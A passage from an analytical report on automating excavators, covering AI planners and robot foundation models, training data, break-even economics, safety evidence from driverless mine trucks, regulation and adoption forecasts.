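So a general supervisor helped the controller in unfamiliar situations but hindered it in familiar ones. On an excavator, that would be a reason to leave ordinary bucket-filling to the controller and call in the general model when, say, a truck has parked in the wrong place. The general model would also need to recognize when not to intervene, which even the strongest one in this test did poorly.

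Supervising a moving robot was difficult as well. The models steered a simulated robot dog while an existing walking program controlled its legs. The best model scored 54 out of 100 across 11 navigation tasks, and no model could guide the real robot around one loop of an office corridor. The models often lost track of where the robot was. Telling them which way it was facing improved every score, and an excavator's positioning system can provide that information too.

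Researchers in Japan have tried language models as planners for real earthmoving machines. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user types an instruction such as "Load the soil onto a dump truck," and a language model turns it into a sequence of steps chosen from seven fixed skills. The excavator can drive somewhere, return its arm to the starting position, dig and dump, level soil, or gather it. The truck can drive and tip.

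The model also writes conditions that link the machines. For example, the truck may pull up beside the excavator only when the excavator's arm is back in its starting position. A second language model converts the sequence into a program for each machine, and ordinary control software carries out the movements. If a condition stops being true during a step, the software interrupts that step.

Tsutsumi and colleagues tried 30 instructions in simulation and reported success rates of up to 93%. They also used the system to run a real excavator and dump truck together. A 7% failure rate would be far too high for bucket strokes, but it's less serious for plans, because a person can check a plan before anything moves. But the instructions were fairly simple. One of the more complicated was to share four loads between two trucks, which is much easier than replanning a site after a night of rain.

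A better language model could make these plans more reliable and handle vaguer instructions. It wouldn't fill the bucket any faster, because the digging skill is separate software that the language model only calls.

In *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates*, Xiao (2026) also gives the general model more of the foreman's job than the operator's. Reinforcement learning plans the movements of a mobile crane, while ChatGPT 5 updates the construction progress, passes safety information to the control system and writes reports. Xiao tested the method by building full-scale retaining walls.

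### Speeding up the engineering

A general model can also help people program a machine that it doesn't control or supervise. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025).

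The following year, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials.

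These tasks, which included connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner, are similar to some of the work of fitting a retrofit kit to an unfamiliar excavator. The robot came with software for walking, so the tasks didn't include controlling its joints. The human teams were beginners, and a robotics engineer would have been harder to beat.

Opus 4.7 failed at the part of the task most like operating a machine. It could write a program that moved the robot behind the ball, but the program couldn't nudge the ball to its destination, which requires detecting when the ball has drifted and correcting the next push. People could do this with a hand controller after some practice. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to do it, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

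Berman and colleagues tested a more relevant engineering skill, designing the training for a robot controller. They gave each model a simulator, a graphics processor and up to four hours to write the reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers, and later Claude models did better than earlier ones. But none of the models' methods, including writing reward functions, got a simulated humanoid up from the floor.

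This could help with excavators because ETH's digging controllers were produced by the same kind of training in simulation. An AI that designed better rewards and faster soil simulators could shorten months of work. Someone would still have to test the resulting controller in real ground.

There is one published example of general models helping a company that runs driverless excavators. The company, Bedrock, needs to label huge amounts of video from excavator cabs so that its engineers can find clips of a particular tool or task. AWS's *Scaling data annotation using vision-language models to power physical AI systems* describes how Bedrock used general models that interpret images to identify the attachment on the excavator's arm. The models did badly at first because they had learned from web pictures, which rarely show a trenching bucket from the driver's seat through dust.

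The engineers compared several models and wrote prompts describing each tool and which tools were easy to confuse. Accuracy on 130 test videos rose from 34% to 70%. Labelling cost $10 per hour of video, so a million hours would cost about $10 million, and about 30% of the labels could be wrong. Wrong labels can be acceptable here, since they may only waste an engineer's time or slightly degrade the training data.

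AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells this service and gives no figures to support its claim that the labels sped up deployment. Still, the example concerns real excavators, and better image models would probably improve the labels.

### Robot foundation models

Developers usually build a robot foundation model by taking a general AI model that can already interpret images and text, training it further on recordings of many robots, and then adapting it to one robot and task. The resulting system, often called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

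Training on broad data seems to work better than training from scratch on each task. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison that covered 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. On nearly all tasks, a pretrained model adapted to the task did at least as well as models trained only on that task. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it tidied bedrooms almost as well as a model trained on those homes, though it often needed more than one try.

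In the AI newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark reports a stronger result from 2026. The household robot company Sunday gave its models a small amount of extra training in its own buildings, and found that this training carried over better to strangers' homes when the pretrained model was larger and better. Its robots folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. Sunday was about to put its robots in customers' homes, so it had a strong incentive to publish its best results.

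In an August 2026 essay, Amelia Michael argues that progress in robotics depends only weakly on the most capable general models (frontier models). Robotics companies start with small, openly available models that process images and language, then use their own data to improve the robot. Physical Intelligence's π0 contains a language and image model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Figure's humanoid uses one with 7 billion. Once such a model can recognise a cup and interpret the instruction "pick up the cup", a better model doesn't necessarily improve the robot's grasp.

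The history of robot models supports her. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA outperformed the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X. Larger models therefore don't always perform better, although these two also differed in other ways.

Clark, however, thinks Project Fetch shows that robots may improve as "a natural dividend of increased intelligence" in general models. The two views are compatible, since Project Fetch measured how quickly Claude could write software for an existing robot, and Michael is mainly describing what limits the robot's movements. Michael's point is more important for digging, because filling a bucket requires little understanding of language.

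### Foundation models for excavators

The closest thing to a foundation model for excavators is *ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich. It is one neural network trained to dig, dump, move the empty bucket and recover after hitting something buried. The network has the same basic design as a language model but only 25 million parameters, 120 times fewer than the language and image model inside π0. Its inputs are numbers such as joint positions, forces and soil heights, not camera images or written instructions, so it uses the methods of general AI but none of its knowledge.

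Existing controllers generated 150,000 simulated examples each of digging, dumping and moving the bucket. People added 2,000 examples of recovery by taking over the simulated machine after it hit an obstacle. Collecting all these examples on a real excavator would have taken about a month and a half of non-stop work.

Learning several tasks together improved the network's accuracy on a real excavator, as these average errors show.

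| Task on the real excavator | Trained on that task alone | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the full bucket and dumping | 8.5 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Moving the empty bucket | 11.4 cm | 2.2 cm |

The four-task network then controlled the real machine for six digging cycles, averaging 0.96 cubic metres and 36 seconds per cycle. These results are comparable with those of ETH's earlier system, but they come from less than four minutes of digging.

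ExT's transfer results are more mixed and come only from simulation. Zhai and colleagues trained a version on digging and moving, then used 1,000 examples to teach it to dump. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 12% for a network trained only on those examples. This suggests that people could realistically record enough demonstrations to teach an excavator a new skill.

But broad training didn't help the network at first in unfamiliar conditions. With a new soil, a new bucket shape or a stepped limit on digging depth, its success rate fell about as much as an ordinary digging controller's. It did retrain much faster, adapting after 600,000 simulated steps, while the ordinary controller needed about 115 million and lost much of its earlier skill. So a contractor who swapped buckets might still need to send the software back for an update.

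The closest test of whether a robot foundation model can work on industrial vehicles as well as robot arms used a forklift. Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading*, adapted π0.5 to a forklift one-fourteenth of full size. It had to lift a pallet from a toy-sized truck, reverse, find a coloured zone named in the prompt and put the pallet there. They used 9.38 hours of simulated driving and 0.8 hours of real driving, then ran 72 trials across four versions of the model, and showed that the system could complete the job.

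The forklift model reused the part of π0.5 that interprets images and instructions, which had already been trained on robot data. The part that generates movements started from random values, so the model had to learn to drive from forklift examples. An excavator model might similarly start with the ability to recognise a truck but have to learn to fill the bucket from scratch.

Most other work on excavators has stayed in simulation. In *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a network that turns camera images and a marked digging area into joystick commands. They trained it on pairs of examples showing the same scene with different marks, because networks like this tend to ignore the mark and copy the usual movement. A general model could conveniently direct such a controller by marking where to dig on an image, but they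 have tested the method only in simulated soil.

Bedrock's excavators use a learned model in real work. According to Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*, the model senses the surroundings, plans the machine's motion and carries out the task. It isn't clear whether Bedrock started from someone else's general model or trained its own from scratch, so we can't tell from its success how much general AI contributed.

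### How much data excavators have

Michael points out that robotics has no equivalent of the text on the internet, which people had already written for other reasons and AI companies could collect in bulk. Collecting robot data usually requires someone to operate a robot by remote control while a computer records every movement. Video of people working is plentiful, but it doesn't show which commands a robot would need to send to its motors.

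The table compares some of the collections used to train robots.

| System | Type of data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, robot arms | Recorded robot tasks | 970,000 episodes |
| π0, several kinds of robot | In-house recordings | About 10,000 hours |
| ExT, excavator | Simulation | 452,000 episodes, about 1,100 hours |
| Oishi and Ito, model forklift | Simulation and remote driving | 9.38 hours simulated, 0.8 hours real |
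| Bedrock, excavators | Training in the field | Tens of thousands of hours |

Academics seem to have little data on operating heavy machines. Oishi and Ito found no public dataset of forklift operations, and the small excavator in the September 2026 digging experiment learned from 104 scoops. Bedrock may have collected more data than was used to train π0, but the hours aren't directly comparable. Time in the field could include waiting for trucks, and ten thousand hours in one type of soil might be less useful than a thousand hours spread across many.

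Excavators also have an advantage over household robots in collecting training data, because people already operate them all day for work. A company that fits sensors to the machines can record the joystick commands, which ordinary video leaves out, along with the video. If 100 excavators each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 200,000 hours of recordings, 20 times what π0 used, and the contractor would have paid for most of those hours anyway.

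There may also be less to learn in operating an excavator than a robot arm. The controller in *Joint-State Inference for Autonomous Excavators Using Cab-View Vision-Control Fusion* chooses only four commands at a time, for the swing of the cab, the two sections of the arm and the bucket. The robot arm in Anthropic's kitchen took seven commands at a time.

A company with a large fleet could plausibly train a good digging model from recordings of its own machines, without any further progress in general AI. The recordings would be most plentiful for routine loading, which machines repeat thousands of times. They would contain few examples of a worker stepping behind the machine or a bucket touching an unmarked cable, and the company can't safely stage many more.

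### Whether a later model could leap ahead

Michael thinks the weak connection between frontier models and robotics could suddenly become strong. A capable enough model might control robots itself or get very good at directing smaller controllers. It might work out how friction and contact behave and build simulators accurate enough to replace most real-world training. It might extract movements from existing video or invent a new training method. A robotics company could then train a much better robot soon after a new model came out. In that case, forecasts that extrapolate from the slow growth of robot data would predict the improvement too late.

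She gives two main reasons why this might not happen. First, advanced robots might need data that people can gather only through slow, boring work in the real world. One possible sign of this is that coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically sped up robotics. Second, the current approach could produce excellent robot models first, leaving frontier models with little to add.

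The evidence from coding agents is fairly weak because they have improved only recently and robotics projects take a long time to reach building sites. If coding agents still haven't visibly sped up robotics by 2028, Michael's worry about data will be much more convincing.

Much better simulation would help excavators but wouldn't remove every obstacle to automating them. In ETH's boulder experiment, most failures on the real machine happened because the robot lost sight of the rock, which would take better sensing or memory to fix. Even a perfect simulator couldn't show where the pipes under a particular street are, though it could give a machine far more practice at digging cautiously.

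There is direct evidence that general models can plan simple jobs for heavy machines and help engineers prepare training data. The idea that they could also operate the controls rests on analogy with robot arms and robot dogs, which they have so far controlled poorly. It's also unproven that newer general models make digging faster or more reliable. To test this, a company could keep the same excavator, sensors and site, replace only the general model with a newer one, and measure how much the machine digs and how often it needs help.

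## What decides whether driverless digging pays and is permitted?

A contractor choosing between a driverless excavator and one with an operator needs to know how much the driverless machine digs and how often it needs help. A slower machine can still save money because it doesn't need a full-time operator, but most of that saving disappears if trucks have to wait for it. The machine also has to be safe around people, which is harder to prove than digging speed.

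### How slow a driverless machine can afford to be

An hour of digging with an operator in the cab costs M + w, where M is the hourly cost of the machine and anything that has to wait for it, and w is the hourly cost of the operator. An hour of driverless digging costs M + A + w/n, where A is the hourly cost of the autonomy system and w/n is the machine's share of a supervisor's cost, if the supervisor costs as much as an operator and looks after n machines.

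Suppose the driverless machine moves p times as much soil per hour as one with an operator. It is cheaper per cubic metre when

(M + w/n + A) / p < M + w

which means that

p > (M + w/n + A) / (M + w)

For example, take M = $120, w = $60, n = 4 and A = $25. An hour costs $180 with an operator and $160 without one, so the driverless machine saves money if p is above 160/180, or 0.89, which means it can be up to 11% slower.

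If three trucks are also waiting to be filled, and each costs $100 an hour including its driver, M rises to $420 and p must exceed 460/480, or about 0.96. Removing the operator still saves $20 an hour, but a delay now also means paying for idle trucks.

Some of the robots in the digging experiments would pass one test and fail the other. ETH's excavator took 32 seconds per cycle, while human operators typically take 30, so p would be about 0.94 if the buckets were equally full. That is fast enough for a machine working alone but too slow when three trucks are waiting. Baidu's loader would pass both tests, since it moved about 15% more soil per hour than the human operator it was compared with.

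Stoppages matter as much as speed. A driverless machine that digs as fast as a person can lose 53 minutes of an eight-hour shift and still be worth using if it works alone, but only 20 minutes if trucks have to wait while it is stopped. A contractor can order fewer trucks for an excavator that is always a bit slow, but can't easily plan around one that stops without warning.

### Real wages and machine prices

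In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Bedrock Robotics co-founder and CEO Boris Sofman*, Sofman, whose company sells autonomy, says an excavator often costs $500,000 and can cost up to $1.5 million. These are the only machine prices here. If a machine lasts 10,000 hours, they work out to $50 to $150 an hour before fuel, repairs and interest, so $120 is a plausible value for M.

An operator cost of $60 an hour looks high for much of the United States, where the median wage is $28.04 an hour. Employers also pay for things like insurance, payroll taxes and holidays. If these add 40%, the operator costs about $39 an hour. The table shows how large p must be at different operator costs, with n = 4 and A = $25 as before.

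| Operator's hourly cost | Excavator alone (M = $120) | Three trucks waiting (M = $420) |
|---|---|---|
| $28, the median US wage with no overheads | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| $39, the same wage plus 40% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| $60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| $90, as might apply on a remote site | 0.80 | 0.92 |

At $39 an hour, the machine has to be almost as productive as a person even with no trucks waiting.

The $25 for autonomy is a guess, but the rule gives an upper limit on what a contractor should pay for it. If the machine digs exactly as much as a person, autonomy is worth at most w − w/n. With an operator cost (w) of $39 an hour and four machines per supervisor (n), that is about $29 an hour, or $58,500 a year for a machine that works 2,000 hours.

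Assigning more machines to each supervisor also helps, though most of the benefit comes from the first few. With the original figures and no trucks waiting, p has to be above 1.14 with one machine per supervisor, 0.97 with two, 0.89 with four, and 0.82 with 25.

Mines have already reached both of the higher numbers. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe a system in which one person remotely supervises up to four partly automated bulldozers, after starting with two. They also quote a controller at a driverless truck mine who said one controller looks after 25 trucks on average, helped by a "builder".

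Such high numbers are hard on controllers. Researchers saw some go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could cover for them. Mines struggle to recruit and keep controllers, so a controller may well cost more than the operators they replace.

The operator's other duties reduce the saving further. If each excavator needs someone on the ground for a quarter of the shift to change attachments, check hoses or guide people past, that adds $15 an hour at the $60 rate and raises the required p from 0.89 to 0.97. This assumes one worker can divide the shift between four machines, which isn't practical when each excavator is on a different street.

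### Night work and labour shortages

Sofman says driverless machines will let contractors bid for jobs that run around the clock. Working more hours a day doesn't reduce the excavator's hourly cost much if it wears out after a fixed number of hours, but finishing sooner can save a lot. If a site costs $10,000 a day to run whether or not anyone digs, cutting the digging from 100 days to 60 saves $400,000.

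Other parts of the job have to keep up, though. The automated bulldozers that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe were in use for 25% more of the time, but the mine had to change its production schedule to benefit. An excavator can load soil at night only if trucks are available and a dump site is open, and neighbours may object to the noise.

Robotics & Automation News also cites a labour shortage, with more than 500,000 open construction jobs and 40% of workers due to retire within a decade. These figures cover every construction trade, so they don't show how scarce excavator operators are. If a shortage raises operators' pay, the break-even rule already includes the increase in w.

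The benefit is larger when a contractor can't find an operator. Suppose a customer pays $200 for the amount of soil that an excavator with an operator moves in an hour. A driverless machine costing $160 an hour covers its costs once p reaches 0.80. The machine would be a poor replacement for an available operator, but using it is better than turning down the job.

### How a company can show that the machine is safe

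In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's mine regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, sets a general standard for driverless operations. They should be at least as safe as could reasonably be expected with drivers, even if they lose communications.

The simplest safeguard, already used in mines, is a closed area with separate roads for light vehicles. Detection systems scan the area for people and vehicles that shouldn't be there. If part of the system fails, the machine should shut down into a safe condition.

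Stopping isn't always the safest response. In one case that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, a driverless truck lost its grip on a wet road, braked heavily and slid another 20 metres, ending up about 4 metres outside its lane. An excavator that freezes while holding a pipe over a trench could also be dangerous. Its designers have to decide which condition is safe at each stage of the job.

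Sofman argues that construction sites are more structured than public roads and lack "unpredictable pedestrians". That is hard to reconcile with the British finding that most deaths involving excavators are of people working nearby. He also expects autonomy to prevent the vast majority of accidents caused by poor visibility, fatigue or inexperience, and cites Waymo's safety record. That record is encouraging about detecting people, but it doesn't show that a machine can safely swing a steel bucket over a trench.

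A long accident-free record is stronger evidence, but it takes many hours to build. If machines run for H hours without a serious accident, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/H. If human operators have one serious accident per million hours, showing that driverless machines do no worse would take three million hours without a serious accident. A hundred excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to reach that total.

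Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless truck sites as at sites with drivers, though the figure is the company's own and compares different sites.

### Accidents with driverless mine trucks

At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the overall rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this as evidence that automation reduces collisions. But their source, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), also reports a much smaller difference between trucks with and without drivers. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11%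 fewer.

Both results can be right. The 90% fall is a change over time across both kinds of truck, so it could partly reflect other improvements at the mine. The 11% gap is the difference between the two kinds, so it is a better guide to the effect of removing drivers, although the trucks may have worked on different roads.

A harmless bump and a fatal crash also each add one to an incident count. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that when two driverless trucks collided on a wet road at Jimblebar, nobody was there to be injured. Similar accidents involving trucks with drivers can be fatal. MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025), an alert from the US mine safety regulator, describes a driver who died when a haul truck went over the bank beside the road into a flooded pit. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) reports that another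 driver died when two haul trucks collided.

Driverless trucks can prevent deaths even if they have nearly as many incidents as trucks with drivers, because no one is in the cab. Emptying excavator cabs would help less, since most of the people excavators kill are outside the cab.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also examined 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents that Western Australia's regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path of a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The summaries describe how incidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because they don't include the hours worked.

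In one of the collisions, a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart at night. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. A construction site could easily have the same problem, because its routes change often.

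In another incident, two workers went to move trucks that had lost communication. The trucks had stopped because the workers' light vehicles were nearby, and the workers didn't realise that the trucks could start again. When the light vehicles' systems were off, the trucks went back to driving themselves. One moved as a worker entered the cab, and the other as a worker was about to climb aboard. WorkSafe WA (2025) recommends defining the states in which people can approach a truck and making those states recognisable in the field. This matters even more for excavators, since people approach them to change the bucket or attach a load.

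Digging machines have been in accidents with driverless vehicles too. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that an excavator operator climbed out during a communications failure. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back to the cab, and a driverless truck hit the excavator's arm. In New South Wales in 2019, a partly automated bulldozer collided with an excavator that had worked its way to the end of a protective bank. A trainee under instruction was remotely supervising three bulldozers at the time.

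Many of the problems arose when people and machines interacted. Some happened even though every component worked as designed, so testing each component separately would not have found them. None of this shows that driverless machines are more dangerous than machines with drivers.

### The rules in force

ISO confirmed the second edition of its safety standard for autonomous earthmoving and mining machines, ISO 17757, in 2024. The standard covers hardware, software and supporting systems such as communications. ISO has a separate standard for remote control. Regulators, customers and courts can use these standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care, although the standards aren't laws in themselves.

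The European Union's rules are more specific. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will apply to new machinery from 20 January 2027. A driverless mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Construction companies therefore may not have to fence every site if their machines' detection is good enough.

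The machine must also have a supervisory function and must not be able to run when that function is off. A remote supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, while doing so. Finishing a difficult scoop remotely would presumably require a separate remote-operation mode.

The rules for the AI itself are less settled. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, moves the detailed requirements for AI in machinery from the EU's general AI law to its machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). In the meantime, the ordinary safety requirements apply, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI law.

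EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that a machine can be sold throughout the EU if it has the CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements. Individual countries can still set rules for how workers use it.

US employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. This duty applies whether or not the machine has a driver, as do the duties to locate buried pipes and have a competent person inspect the trench. Mines must also follow a written safety programme for vehicles and other mobile equipment on the surface. US companies have more freedom to choose their safeguards than under Europe's rules, but less certainty about which ones are enough.

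Western Australia's code covers trucks, loaders, drills and bulldozers in most kinds of mine, but not construction sites. It isn't a law, and a mine can use a different method that is at least as safe, but courts can use the code as evidence of what the mine should have known and done. Mining Technology points out that the code gives no specific advice on heavy rain beyond suspending work in bad weather. The state's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing the code to reflect newer technology and safety law. A separate code, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, now covers haul road design and traffic plans.

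### Liability and labour relations

When an operator hits a gas main, their employer is usually the first to be held responsible. With a driverless excavator, the fault might lie with the contractor, the software company, the manufacturer or whoever marked the pipe. Western Australia's code addresses this by assigning separate responsibilities to the companies that build a driverless system and those that use it. For example, the builder should disclose the remaining risks, and the mine should train its workers and control access.

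Retrofit kits make responsibility harder to assign because they change a machine that another company designed. Under the EU regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. A change is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as devices that alter the existing safety controls. A kit that lets an excavator work with an empty cab could easily meet that test, even if it takes only a day to install.

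Accidents also affect the break-even calculation. If autonomy caused one extra $50,000 accident every 10,000 hours, the accidents would add $5 an hour to costs and raise the required p from 0.89 to 0.92. Insurers may charge more than that at first because they have little experience with these machines.

Unions can delay automation or make it more expensive, but they can also draw attention to safety problems. In August 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said that one driverless truck had hit a shovel and another had overturned. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) notes that the union didn't report any injuries and had often criticised BHP. BHP told Reuters that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the collision with the shovel hadn't put anyone in danger.

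The warning came less than a month after BHP announced that it had finished introducing 33 driverless trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. Because the union had an interest in making automation look dangerous and BHP in making it look safe, regulators have good reason to publish their own investigations.

Companies can reduce opposition by offering workers new jobs. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) reports that Australian mines are changing roles and retraining workers. Moving workers into new roles is easier for a large mine that needs controllers than for a contractor with three excavators.

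### What more capable AI would change

Better AI would help most with the parts of the problem that depend on perception and control.

| Obstacle | Would more capable AI reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Slow digging and frequent stoppages | Yes, until the hydraulics limit the speed |
| Too few machines per supervisor | Yes, if the machines need help less often |
| Failing to notice people nearby | Yes, if the sensors can see them |
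| Trucks queuing | Partly, through better planning |
| Unmarked pipes and intersections | Partly, through caution and better records |
| Changing attachments and repairing hoses | No, not without new hardware |
| Unclear liability and unfinished rules | No, courts and governments have to settle them |

Replacing operators would save a limited amount, even if autonomy were free and needed no supervision. Removing an operator who costs $60 an hour would cut the cost of digging by a third for an excavator working alone, but by only an eighth with three trucks waiting. At $39 an hour, the savings would be about 25% and 8%. Larger savings would have to come from digging faster, working longer or automating the trucks as well.

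More capable AI could speed up safety testing in simulation, but rapid progress could make safety harder to prove. Western Australia's code recommends linking test results to a specific system version, and mines already put considerable effort into testing updates because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. A company that replaces its digging model every few months might never collect three million hours on any one version.

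## How can a date for human-level AI be turned into a date for excavation?

To turn a date for human-level AI into a date for automated excavation, someone has to estimate how long it would then take to develop a machine that can dig on its own, to get contractors and regulators to accept it, and to go from the first sales to ordinary use. Nobody has measured most of these delays for excavators, so the resulting date only illustrates what a set of assumptions implies, though the exercise does show which assumptions matter most.

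### Two routes to a capable machine

Specialist engineers can build a capable machine without general AI, as Bedrock has done for rough digging. The other route is to wait for general AI and then get it to run machines, which adds a transfer delay. A contractor doesn't care which route produced the machine, so the earlier one sets the capability date, C:

C = min(S, G + T)

S is the year specialists succeed, G is the year general AI arrives, and T is the transfer delay. The year in which driverless machines do half of the work in question is then

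D = C + V + A

V is the time needed for validation, meaning the testing, insurance and approvals that come before ordinary commercial use. A is the adoption lag from then until machines do half the work.

Suppose specialists would succeed in 2038, general AI arrives in 2032 and the transfer delay is three years. The capability date is then 2035. If general AI slips by ten years to 2042, the capability date moves only to 2038, because specialists would succeed that year. If general AI arrives five years early, in 2027, the capability date is also five years earlier, in 2030.

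The two routes aren't quite as separate as the formula implies. General models already help with the engineering, so faster progress in general AI probably brings S forward too.

### Why adoption starts slowly

A new technology's share of a market tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new customers. The usual formula is the logistic curve. If p is the driverless share of the work, the ratio p/(1 − p) doubles in a fixed time. While p is small, p itself doubles in almost the same time.

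At a 1% share the ratio is 1/99, and at 50% it is 1, so the ratio must double log₂ 99, or about 6.6, times. That takes about 13 years if it doubles every two years, or about 6.6 years if it doubles every year.

The share can stay low for years before it rises quickly. With a doubling every two years, it is still only 14% eight years after it passes 1%, but it reaches half about five years later. A straight-line projection from the 14% share would give a date that is far too late.

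### What the haulage record suggests

Haul trucks have run without drivers for longer than any other type of heavy machine. According to Mining Technology, driverless and remote-controlled machines made up less than 1% of key mining equipment in 2020, 12 years after the first commercial driverless trucks. Adoption was slow because of high capital costs, poor connectivity, old systems that were hard to integrate, and doubtful returns for smaller mines. By November 2025 the share was 4.2%.

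The ratio doubles 2.1 times as the share rises from 1% to 4.2%, so it doubled about every 2.4 years, or faster if the 2020 share was well below 1%. At that pace, the share for mining equipment would reach half around 2036. The adoption lag would total 28 years, including the 12 it took to reach 1%.

The number of haul trucks has grown less evenly. It rose by 39% in the year to May 2022, according to Mining Technology, and by 38% in the year to November 2024, according to the magazine MINE. It then rose by 84% in the year to July 2025 and by 48% in the year to July 2026. The number has grown very differently in China than in other countries. The figures for July 2026 come from GlobalData.

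| Driverless haul trucks | May 2022 | July 2026 | Doubling time | Years from 1% to half at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,068 | 5,684 | 1.7 years | 11 |
| China | 69 | 3,843 | 9 months | 5 |
| All other countries | 999 | 1,841 | 4.7 years | 31 |

The early Chinese count may have missed some trucks, which would exaggerate the growth. But other evidence from China also suggests fast growth. Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO* puts driverless trucks at 1.1% of Chinese mining truck sales in 2021 and 16.1% in 2025, which is nearly one doubling a year. The article also quotes a consultancy's forecast that driverless trucks will make up over half of sales and over 40% of the trucks in use by 2030.

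EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) estimates that China had about 6,000 active driverless mining trucks in June 2026, more than GlobalData counts worldwide. About 1,500 of them had started work in the previous six months. 张 (2026) reported that an official of the national coal association expects the total to pass 10,000 in 2026 or 2027. At the current pace of 3,000 trucks a year, it would reach that number in late 2027.

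The suppliers aren't necessarily making money from this growth. EACON's fleet nearly doubled in a year, but the company lost 189 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

Forecasters have underestimated the growth more than once. In 2022, Mining Technology reported that just over 1,800 trucks were expected by the end of 2025, but there were already more than twice that many by July of that year. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence that later growth will be slow.

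### How far the comparison holds for construction

Automated truck loading on large sites might follow an adoption curve like that of automated haulage, since the machines are expensive, work long hours and repeat one task. The technology is also more mature than it was in 2008. EACON's trucks can now run over public 4G networks, and in the first half of 2026 the company cut the road width they need by more than 20%, so later adopters may not have to rebuild their sites as the first mines did.

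Ownership is more spread out on small jobs than in mines. Ten mines have 30% of all the driverless and remote-controlled equipment in Mining Technology's figures, and EACON's largest fleet has 566 trucks at a single mine, so one owner's decision can convert hundreds of machines. Converting 566 excavators that dig drains and foundations might take several hundred decisions by people who each own one or two. China also has regulations that encourage coal mines to automate, but street trenching has no equivalent.

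Two kinds of earthmover can go electric at very different rates, even in the same country. *Zero-emission construction machinery in China, 2025* (2025), from the clean-transport research group ICCT, reports that electric models rose from 1.1% of Chinese loader sales in early 2023 to 17.1% two years later, doubling roughly every six months. Electric models were only 0.08% of excavator sales. In December 2025, 22% of the loaders sold were electric, but only 39 of the 23,095 excavators were, according to Yieh's *China's excavator & loader sales report in Dec 2025 and full-year 2025*.

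Many of the same manufacturers sell both machines. ICCT suggests that electric models do best where charging is practical and the savings are convincing, and those conditions evidently favour loaders. The conditions that made driverless trucks spread could likewise be specific to trucks.

### How many excavators there are, and how long they last

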